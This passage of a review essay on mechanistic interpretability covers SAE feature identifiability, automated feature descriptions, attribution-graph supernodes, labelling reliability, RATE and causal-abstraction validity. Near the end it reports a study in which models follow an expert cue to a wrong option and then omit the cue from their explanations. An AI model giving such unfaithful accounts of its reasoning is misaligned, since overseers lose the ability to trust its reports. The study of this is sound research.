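The proof also assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, and that the researcher has correctly specified how many concepts vary in the data and how many change in an average pair. Researchers rarely know either number. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues report that the method still works reasonably well when the first number is set too high.

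### Looking, weighing and a magnet

If the data determine which concepts can be distinguished, the result depends on what an investigator can observe or do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. An investigator can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but can with a magnet. They call the interactions available to an investigator "affordances", and argue that evidence can only identify a set of explanations that those interactions cannot tell apart.

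Which variables an algorithm can identify depends on the researcher's tools, but not on the researcher's opinions, so researchers with the same tools will identify the same variables. Some concepts are easy to separate because researchers can write new texts. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of reviews, so that all the film reviews are negative, a researcher can quickly add "The film was wonderful". Separating "true" from "widely believed" is harder, because the texts have to include false statements that many people believe.

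How much a researcher needs to identify also depends on the purpose. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, any invertible linear mixture of the true variables is enough to sort texts into two classes, because a straight boundary between the classes stays straight. Steering a model may require only the right block of coordinates, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates.

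Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that theorems matter even for methods that work in practice, because practical success often fails to carry over to new cases. For instance, some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when somebody paraphrases the question. A theorem does not prevent such failures, but researchers can use it to work out which assumption to check. With the blend of sentiment and topic, they would know to look for pairs in which only one of the two changes.

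### Learning a whole causal model

SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders return a list of variables but not the causal relations between them. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) aim to learn the entire high-level model from low-level measurements. They point out that researchers can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but have no comparable starting point for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

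Their method starts from a graph of which low-level variables influence which. Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 each influence units 4, 5 and 6, which takes nine arrows. One can replace these with a single hidden factor that takes input from the first three units and influences the other three, which takes six. In general, the table A of influences between units splits into two smaller tables:

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

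Q records which units influence which factors, and R records which units each factor influences. The symbol ◇ is a matrix product in which one unit influences another if at least one factor connects them. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the units. Unlike causal feature learning, the method does not require the researcher to pick an outcome first.

However, different sets of factors can produce the same graph, and Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised objectives usually have many equivalent solutions. They therefore assume that every factor has "anchors", which are units that influence only that factor and units that only that factor influences. The researcher does not need to know which units are anchors. Given this and some further assumptions, the data determine the high-level model, except that its variables can be re-expressed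 in simple ways.

It is unclear how well this method carries over to language models. When every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, a single factor reproduces all the connections between them, which explains nothing. To get a more useful answer, the researcher has to decide which influences are too weak to count. Rotating the activations first may also change the answer, because the graph then connects directions instead of units. Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with a known answer and on a network that does arithmetic, where they could judge the factors only qualitatively.

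### How much choice is left?

All of these methods require the researcher to make choices, but for some features the choices have little effect. If a feature appears with almost every seed and in every larger dictionary, a researcher who chose other reasonable settings would have found it too. The post's argument is weak for these features and much stronger for features that appear in only one of nine runs.

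The researcher's remaining choices, such as the dictionary size or the sparsity penalty, also differ from naming SUBJECT NUMBER and searching for it. Each affects thousands of features at once, so it would be hard to adjust in favour of one hypothesis.

But researchers study only a few of the 131,072 features in a large SAE, and the way they select them can reintroduce their own concepts. If they search for the feature that best separates singular from plural sentences, they have used the concept of grammatical number, and a feature for animate plural nouns may rank below one that fits the textbook definition.

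## How far do names and labels decide what an explanation says?

A sparse autoencoder returns each feature as a numbered direction. A person or a model then looks at texts in which the feature is active and gives it a name, such as "animate plural noun". Readers of a paper usually see the name and only a few of the texts, if any, so a careless name can lead them to accept a false claim about the feature even when the measurement is sound.

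### How a feature gets its description

Large SAEs have far too many features for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually hand the work to language models:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model some of these texts and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second model, together with new texts, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
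4. Score the description by how good the predictions are.

In OpenAI's original version, the second model predicted how active the feature would be at every token. In a cheaper version, called detection, it predicts only whether a text activates the feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the system that introduced detection cut costs about 150-fold, partly by using open models. The usual score is the probability that the second model ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

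The score depends heavily on the texts in step 3. Suppose a feature responds only to animate plural nouns, and none of the non-activating test texts contains a plural. The description "plural nouns" will then score as well as "animate plural nouns". A text about lamps would separate the two descriptions, because only the first would wrongly predict that the feature is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder test texts, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two models from different companies write descriptions and test each other's.

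### Descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks with random weights. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with randomised weights or the weights from before training. For each SAE, they scored the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar, especially in the larger models. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

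The control suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the word "trainers" into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. One such feature, from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, had top examples about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes, but its description began "Nouns denoting people who train others". A reader would think the feature represents a concept, when it seems to respond to a single word.

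Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features that were active on many different tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, the spread stayed low. So the trained networks contain more abstract features, but the average description score does not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say they are criticising the score, not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from training.

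*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, followed up on this by comparing SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model did much better on most tests that use known concepts, such as classifying texts with only a few features. Their description scores were only slightly higher, and they did worse on one test. *SAEBench* warns that its tests were meant for comparing SAEs on one model, so even the large differences should be treated with some caution. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high detection scores on a random GPT-2, but training with different seeds did not produce the same features. Repeating the training can therefore expose a problem that the description score misses.

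In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made parts of the SAE random. These SAEs had an average description score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. In the variant that came closest to ordinary SAEs, the feature directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning, and the description scores came from a single run. Even so, a gap of 0.03 is too small for the score to be used as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

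### Would another team pick the same features?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked how much a feature's score changes when researchers change the procedure and leave the feature alone. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. Their measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

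reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

They call values below 0.5 poor. The table gives the results for detection, the most stable of the four scores they tested.

| What they changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
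| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Some of the low reliability in the first row may be legitimate, because a feature for legal terms should score differently on computer code. This reason does not apply to the second row. The ten best-described features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. These figures do not mean that every description is bad, because reliability is also low when all the features are about equally good. Average scores were fairly steady. On Pythia-160M, mean detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections of text. The problem arises when a researcher builds an explanation on the features with the best scores, because another draw would have produced a different list.

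### Grouping features under one name

The variable in a published explanation is often a group of features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by drawing attribution graphs. The method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes, replaces the model's MLPs with a substitute that imitates them using more interpretable parts, then traces how these parts influence one another on a particular prompt. The raw graphs are complicated, so the researchers often combined features with similar roles by hand into a named "supernode". For example, they combined several features related to Texas into one supernode.

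Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If the researchers put the Dallas features in one group and the Texas features in another, the graph has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If they put them all in one group called "places in Texas", the graph has one step. The features and their influences are the same in both cases, but only the first graph supports the claim that the model works out the state before the capital.

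Besides grouping features, Lindsey and colleagues activated, suppressed or swapped features and supernodes in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph. In the Dallas example, one could replace the Texas features with California features and leave the Dallas features unchanged. If the answer changes to Sacramento, that is a good reason to keep the Texas and Dallas groups separate.

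The swap is better evidence for the boundary between the groups than for the name "Texas". The same result would follow if the group represented only "the place whose capital is Austin". To justify the name, a researcher would also have to show that the swap changes answers about the state's largest city or its governor. Two of the features in the group might also produce the whole effect, with the rest included because they looked similar.

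Automating the grouping removes some of this freedom. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that measures how features respond to prompts in which one concept varies, then groups the features that respond alike. On two graphs about capital cities, the groups averaged 0.53 and 0.83 on two measures of how much of the model's computation a graph accounts for. Neither score depends on whether the names are accurate, and a person still chooses which concepts to vary.

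### Tokens, sentences and paragraphs

The same problem of size comes up when researchers explain the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose the sentence as their unit. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. They studied 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences per solution.

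The researchers first tried an older measure of a sentence's importance. They interrupted the model just before and just after the sentence, demanded a final answer 100 times at each point, and compared the answers. They found this measure too limited and developed three methods of their own. For one of these, resampling, they had the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. They then compared the final answers, counting runs from the earlier point only if the model wrote something different in place of the sentence. The other two methods measure how much attention the model later gives the sentence, and how later sentences change when the researchers block that attention.

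The most important sentences were calculations under the older measure, but plans and expressions of doubt under resampling. One of the problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows how this can happen. The model's first idea was 20, or four for each of the five digits. An invented ending might read: "But wait, does the first digit need all four? In binary, 6 is 110, so the answer is 19." If we make the model answer after each sentence, its answer changes only after the second. But if the model almost always finds the mistake once it has asked the question, the first sentence determines the outcome.

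If the unit is a paragraph, both sentences belong to one step that corrects the answer, so researchers can't ask which sentence mattered. If the unit is a token, they might attribute the correction to "wait". None of these descriptions is false. The LessWrong post leaves the choice of unit to human judgement. That seems right for deciding which question to ask, but once researchers have settled on a question, such as where a small edit would change the final answer, they can test which unit best predicts the effects of new edits.

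Bogdan and colleagues also had a language model sort the sentences into eight categories, and the finding about plans and calculations depends on that sorting. The sentence "But wait, 6 is 110 in binary" contains both an expression of doubt and a calculation. Its importance counts towards whichever category the labelling rule assigns it to.

### What disagreement does to a result

Suppose two people label the same 100 texts as "helpful" or "not helpful" and agree on 80 of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each marks half the texts as helpful, they would agree on about 50 even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

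κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The same 80% can mean much less when one label is rare. In the right-hand column, each person marks only ten texts as helpful.

| | Half marked helpful | A tenth marked helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say helpful | 40 | 0 |
| Both say not helpful | 40 | 80 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
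| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

In the second case, they never agree that a text is helpful, so a study of helpful texts could not rely on their labels.

Wrong labels also distort the effects that researchers measure. Suppose users accept 70% of helpful answers and 30% of unhelpful ones, a difference of 0.40. Half the answers are helpful, and a labeller gets 10% of each kind wrong at random. The group labelled "helpful" then has an acceptance rate of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, and the other group has a rate of 0.34. The difference appears to be 0.32. In general, with balanced groups and an error rate e,

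apparent difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

Two labellers who each make independent random errors about 11% of the time would agree on about 80 texts in 100, so a kappa of 0.6 is compatible with a moderate reduction in the measured effect. Random errors only make an effect look smaller, but systematic errors can make one appear where there is none. If a labeller marks every long answer as helpful, and users prefer long answers, helpfulness will appear to matter even if users don't care about it.

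### Two definitions of "helpful"

People can also disagree because they have different variables in mind. The LessWrong post contrasts plain helpfulness with a narrower kind, in which an answer meets the user's request without adding to the provider's legal risk. A reward model rates answers, and developers use its ratings to train other models. Here are four invented answers with scores from an imaginary reward model.

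| Answer | Score | Meets the request | Meets it without legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe the user asked for | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| The exact dose of a medicine | 3 | Yes | No |
| "Please ask your doctor about the dose" | 5 | No | No |
| A reply about something else | 2 | No | No |

Under the first definition, helpful answers score an average of 5.5 and the others 3.5, a difference of 2 points. Under the second, the averages are 8 and 3.3, a difference of 4.7. The two results differ because the definitions differ, not because any answer was mislabelled. The definition also affects how a researcher would intervene. The answer about the dose is already helpful in the first sense, but to make it helpful in the second, a researcher might add a warning, and the experiment would then partly measure the effect of warnings.

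The post's remedy is to write the definition down, have a language model apply it to every text, check a sample by hand, and publish the whole procedure. Other researchers can then repeat the labelling with the same model and wording, or see what to change if they dislike the definition. *ScopeSAE* (2026) does much of this for feature descriptions. It prints the rubric and the full prompt for its model judge, GPT-4o, and compares the judge's labels with those of human annotators. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers also report the collection of texts, how they selected the examples, how many draws they made, the exact version of the model that writes the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability.

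The post suggests that a critic could check a hundred samples. This is enough to catch a bad definition but gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If ten of the hundred labels are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. Even if all the errors are random, an apparent difference of 0.32 could then reflect a true difference between 0.36 and 0.50.

### Rewriting a text twice

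The post offers RATE as an attempt to work in this way. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to know how much a reward model's score changes when one attribute of an answer changes, such as its length or sentiment, and everything else stays the same. Comparing the long answers in a dataset with the short ones won't do, since they may differ in many other ways. So the researchers made their own pairs:

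1. Label each answer as having the attribute or not.
2. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite the answer so that it has the opposite value, and to change nothing else.
3. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite that version back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average the differences over all the answers.

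The subtraction leaves out the original answer because GPT-4o also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite began "It was great", still without typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, 0.

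The method gives the correct average if GPT-4o's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Across all the reviews, the method's estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimates from one rewrite and from no rewrites drifted away from zero.

On real reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller one for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The vowel test supports RATE well, but the correct answer was obvious in that case. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness, and the researchers admit that judging the quality of the rewrites is ultimately subjective.

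Reber and colleagues ask for a more helpful response in one instruction, and for a more helpful response with additional relevant information or clarification in another. The second instruction is more precise, but it would probably also produce longer answers, which would make length part of what "helpful" means. They accept this kind of ambiguity as unavoidable and cite Hernán's paper on water and obesity.

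### A consistent judge can still be wrong

Some of the sample rewrites that Reber and colleagues print show how their method can fail. One answer introduced a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. Asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o wrote "unable to". Asked to reverse this, it wrote that the degree "prepares you". The reward model gave the positive version 0.109 and the negative one 0.039. But the negative version also makes a false or confusing claim, which the positive version removes, so the difference in scores includes the effect of that claim. If GPT-4o does this regularly, the estimate for "sentiment" is partly an estimate for accuracy, and repeating the study with the same method would not correct it.

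Readers could not have noticed this problem from the averages, which is a good argument for publishing the samples as well as the code. The problem also shows that reproducible labels can be wrong. A judge that always mistakes length for helpfulness will give perfectly consistent labels, and two judges trained on similar text may share the mistake and have a high kappa. Van der Ben and colleagues likewise say that passing their stability check does not guarantee that a score is valid. People who check the labels by hand can catch such a mistake if they don't make it themselves.

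Even a perfect labelling rule applies only to texts. RATE can establish that a reward model gives higher scores to positive reviews, but the estimate would be the same whether the model had one internal variable for sentiment or separate reactions to "great", "awful" and many other words. To find a sentiment variable inside the model, a researcher would still have to choose a site and a class of maps and then intervene on the activations. A published rule at least lets two teams search for the same thing.

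A feature that matches the rule perfectly may not be the variable either. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. Some features were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer, so that name was an accurate label for their activity. Removing one of these features lowered the model's preference for the name, but the model still got 98% of the sentences right with fifteen of them removed. The more exclusively a feature responded to its name, the less effect it tended to have on the answer (a correlation of −0.56), so a researcher who picked the features with the cleanest labels would have included some that mattered least to the answer. This correlation comes from a handful of features in one small model and may not hold elsewhere.

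## Can an explanation built on chosen variables be correct and reproducible?

People who doubt an explanation of a network may doubt that it is correct, reproducible or unique. An explanation is correct if its claims about the network are true for the inputs and interventions it covers. It is reproducible if a second team following the published procedure gets the same result, and unique if no other explanation passes the same tests.

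Each property can hold without the other two. Take an invented network with two activations, both −1 after a singular subject and 1 after a plural one, which gives "are" if their sum is above 0. Three teams study it:

- The first team searches for a direction that carries SUBJECT NUMBER. It starts at random and stops as soon as every swap gives the predicted verb, which happens at (0.28, 0.96). Swapping from "keys" into "key" changes the activations from (−1, −1) to about (−0.31, 1.38), so the network gives "are". The claim that swaps along this direction control the verb is correct. But another run ends at (0.96, 0.28), 57 degrees away, which works just as well.
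- The second team claims that the network gives "are" when the noun ends in "s". It tests "key", "keys", "lamp" and "lamps" and publishes everything. The result is reproducible, but the claim is false for "children", and SUBJECT NUMBER fits the same four nouns.
- The third team compares "ends in s" with "is animate" on a few nouns that it does not list. Only "ends in s" passes, so it is unique among the candidates. It is still false, and another team that happens to pick "child" and "children" will get a different result.

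The first team could add a rule, such as choosing the direction whose swap changes the sum the most. Only (0.71, 0.71) satisfies this rule, so the result would become unique and reproducible, but no more correct.

### Does the network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is a fact about which explanation is correct. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, which leave structure inside it. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation", and hold that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

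The best argument for this view is that networks can reach the same answers in different ways. One network might choose a verb form by finding the head noun and using its number, while another has memorised a long list of sentences. If both give the right verb on every sentence in the list, we cannot tell them apart by their outputs on that list, but we can by their intermediate steps. It seems odd to deny that these steps are facts about the networks.

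The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a match between the explanation and the network. The explanation has values such as "plural" while the network has numbers, so the researcher has to choose a translation, and if every translation is allowed, nearly every algorithm will match. The researcher also has to choose a measure of closeness. Suppose explanation X's prediction of an activation is off by 0.1 on 95 sentences out of 100 and by 3 on the other five, while explanation Y's is off by 0.3 on all of them. X has the lower average error, 0.245 compared with 0.3, but Y has the lower average squared error, 0.09 compared with about 0.46.

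Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that somebody must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who needs guarantees about a critical system will want a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They also accept that researchers bring theories with them. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear.

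This leaves a modest realism, in which researchers choose the question and the measure, and the network determines the answer. This view seems right about correctness, but it does not ensure that researchers can identify a single explanation in practice. Even if there is only one ur-explanation, the available tests may leave thousands of candidates for it, as they did in the XOR networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that a network may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

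### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations of one small network, and ask whether understanding requires a unique one. On a pragmatic view it does not, because an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and change the network's behaviour. Pluralists add that different purposes may call for different explanations. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Angela Potochnik, among others, for the idea that a good explanation suits the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use it.

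This view is appealing in the case of the first team's two directions, because an engineer who wants to change the verb can use either one and would gain nothing from knowing which is the "real" direction for SUBJECT NUMBER.

However, prediction and control are easy to achieve in cases a researcher has already tested. Anyone with a copy of the network can find its output for a sentence by running it, so an explanation is mostly useful for cases nobody has run. Two explanations that agree on every tested case may disagree on untested ones, as the NAND-first and NOR-first readings do about a swap. Control is also a weak test, because the map itself can produce it. The linear map for gender and verbs let researchers control Pythia-1b's verbs without showing how the model normally chooses them. A pragmatist therefore has to say which untested cases matter. Alternatively, those who think understanding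 requires uniqueness can adopt stricter criteria, as Méloux and colleagues suggest.

### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues judge explanations by whether they hold in new cases. They point out that researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, often want to know how it will respond to further training, and rarely have an exact definition of the task. Their example is a child who does the matching task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she solves it the way the B circuit does, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the variable for the second pair represented "same" only within a limited domain, at best.

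This standard can favour one explanation over another without assuming that the network contains exactly one explanation. But it has to judge explanations by how accurately they predict behaviour, not by whether the behaviour succeeds. If a child has learned a rule that works only for faces, the correct explanation predicts that she will fail with arrows. Somebody also has to decide which new cases count as tests of an explanation.

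Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables help with such predictions. They took high-level models from earlier research, located the variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DAS, and tried to predict whether the model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. There were five tasks:

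- IOI: complete sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the drink
- PriceTag: say whether a price lies between two others
- RAVEL: recall facts
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP: follow an instruction

For each task, they made two changes, such as adding typos or rewording the prompt, that should not affect the solution but lowered the model's accuracy.

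They compared four methods. The first measures confidence by the probability the model gave its answer. The second trains a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. The other two are new and start from the causal variable. One of them, value probing, trains a classifier to recognise the activations for each value of the variable, and treats an answer as more reliable when the new activations clearly belong to one value.

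The fourth method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for the John and Mary sentences, where the variable is whether the right name comes first or second:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and save the activations that represent the variable.
2. Swap them into k familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
3. For each one, work out from the high-level model which name should now follow. If the variable's value is "second", it should be the second name in the familiar sentence.
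4. Count how often the model gives that name.

score = (number of swaps with the predicted answer) / k

A high score suggests that the model has computed the variable properly for the new sentence, so its answer is probably right.

The table gives one change per task. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random correctly answered prompt above a random wrongly answered one, so 0.5 is chance. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

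| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
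| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The contrast with the probe is clearest in PriceTag. The probe scored higher on familiar prompts (0.96 against 0.91), but when the currency format changed, it dropped to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation dropped only to 0.86. Value probing was usually weaker than the other methods that used the causal variable.

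This is good evidence that researchers can use causal variables to learn something about inputs they have not studied. But some of the success depends on the researcher's knowledge of the task. The 0.86 for PriceTag comes from a version that extracts the answer from the model's text, which requires knowing what counts as an answer. A version that uses only the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.62, no better than confidence.

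Representations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but this no longer held once IIA was close to 1. Some representations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly on unfamiliar prompts, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest using predictive success to choose between representations with similar IIA.

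The experiment did not compare two rival high-level models of the same task, so it does not show that prediction picks out a single explanation. Repeating it with "and-or" and "and-or-and", which give the same answers through different variables, would help test whether it does.

### A valid abstraction that predicts wrongly

The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a causal abstraction that is valid on one set of inputs and fails on another. In a simple version, a network has two inputs, x1 and x2. Activation A copies x1, activation B copies x2, and the output is A, so B has no effect on the output. Suppose the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

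The high-level model has one intermediate variable, V, which copies the input and determines the output. We can match V to B, the irrelevant activation. The post's definition of abstraction requires only that each high-level intervention can be carried out in the network in some way. We can carry out "set V to 1" by setting both A and B to 1, and "set V to 0" by setting both to 0. The network and the high-level model then give the same output for both inputs after every intervention.

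The abstraction fails as soon as the inputs can differ:

| Input | A | B, matched to V | Network's output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers can expose the mistake by changing only the activation matched to V, because setting B alone to 1 on input (0, 0) leaves the output at 0. But a linear map can bring the mistake back, as in the parasite feature for gender. In the coordinates (B, A − B), setting the first to 1 while holding the second at 0 also sets A to 1.

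In the comments, one reader objected that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any abstraction that is valid on a finite list of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on that list but differently on the next input. The post's author agreed, found this unsurprising, and added that researchers should think harder about which assumptions would rule such cases out. The author mainly objected that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the original two inputs, and saw the wrong prediction as a result of that error.

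Another reader wanted to keep explanations that hold only on narrow sets of inputs, because networks learn mechanisms that usually work but sometimes fail. This reader would accept the abstraction if it explicitly stated the condition "x1 = x2". The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct, but the abstraction still would not explain the mechanism well.

Both have a point, and they disagree about less than it may seem. Setting B alone to 1 on input (0, 0) puts the network in the state A = 0, B = 1, which the new input (0, 1) also produces. If researchers allow that state, an experiment can refute the abstraction without any new input. Otherwise, no permitted experiment can separate A from B, and "V determines the output" is correct only as a statement about the two together. Researchers who report the condition on inputs should therefore also report which internal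 states they allowed.

### Stating the assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that every paper making a causal claim should include this kind of information. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the claim to follow from the experiment. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the swap does not activate a dormant pathway, as it did in the network that copies a number. A large effect on the output does not show whether this assumption holds.

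In the main one of their two audits, a single coder examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None contained a test that they judged able to refute such an assumption, and three had a partial check of how sensitive their conclusions were. Five presented a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions the claim needed. Only two separated them clearly, and both were about how methods fail.

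In the second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no dedicated section, and they found that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted a measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can hardly show whether the main text has such a section, so the zero out of 30 adds little to the first audit's zero out of ten. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed their assumptions was also low, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the first audit deliberately and say they are not estimating how common the problem is. Their argument does not need an estimate, because readers cannot assess a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

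They propose that authors do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. Test each core assumption, show how sensitive the conclusion is to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

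Authors may copy a standard paragraph from one paper to the next, and Lin and Liu ask reviewers to watch for this. The fourth and fifth requirements would be the hardest to meet with stock phrases.

*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a position paper about using machine learning to propose scientific mechanisms, suggests that researchers who cannot rule out the alternatives should report which ones remain. For instance, the first team could report that many directions control the verb and give two of them.

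### A control for each variable

Listing an assumption does not test it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a control that matches the real intervention as closely as possible in the other ways it could affect the result, but leaves out the identity of the variable. Since a perfect match is not achievable, researchers must also check and report the remaining differences. The claim then rests on how much the real intervention exceeds the control:

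specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

The test case is a multiple-choice question with an added sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models were asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other did in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model uses the cue when writing an explanation that doesn't mention it.

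Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence for such a claim, and each needs its own control:

- A few components carry most of the effect. The control is a set of components from similar layers that matter as much in general.
- Activations from the answering run change the explanation when a researcher swaps them in. The control is to swap in activations from a run with a different cue, or with neutral text of the same length.
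- A direction predicts which cue the model saw, and changing it changes the output. The control is a direction that the same procedure finds after the researcher has shuffled the cue labels.

The third control, a direction trained on shuffled labels, mattered most. In one model, changing this direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect of changing the direction trained on the real labels, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. Many researchers would not have run this control, because the real-label direction already predicted the cue very well (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and changing it had a clearly larger effect than changing a random direction with matching geometry.

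None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts. Changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the answer, and the control did not separate these two variables, so the result might reflect agreement rather than the cue itself.

For Eftekharizadeh, passing the control is necessary but not sufficient to establish the claim. Failing it means only that the experiment has not established the claim, because the model may use the cue elsewhere or in a non-linear form. This rule is sensible, but a researcher still has to decide which alternative explanations the control should exclude.

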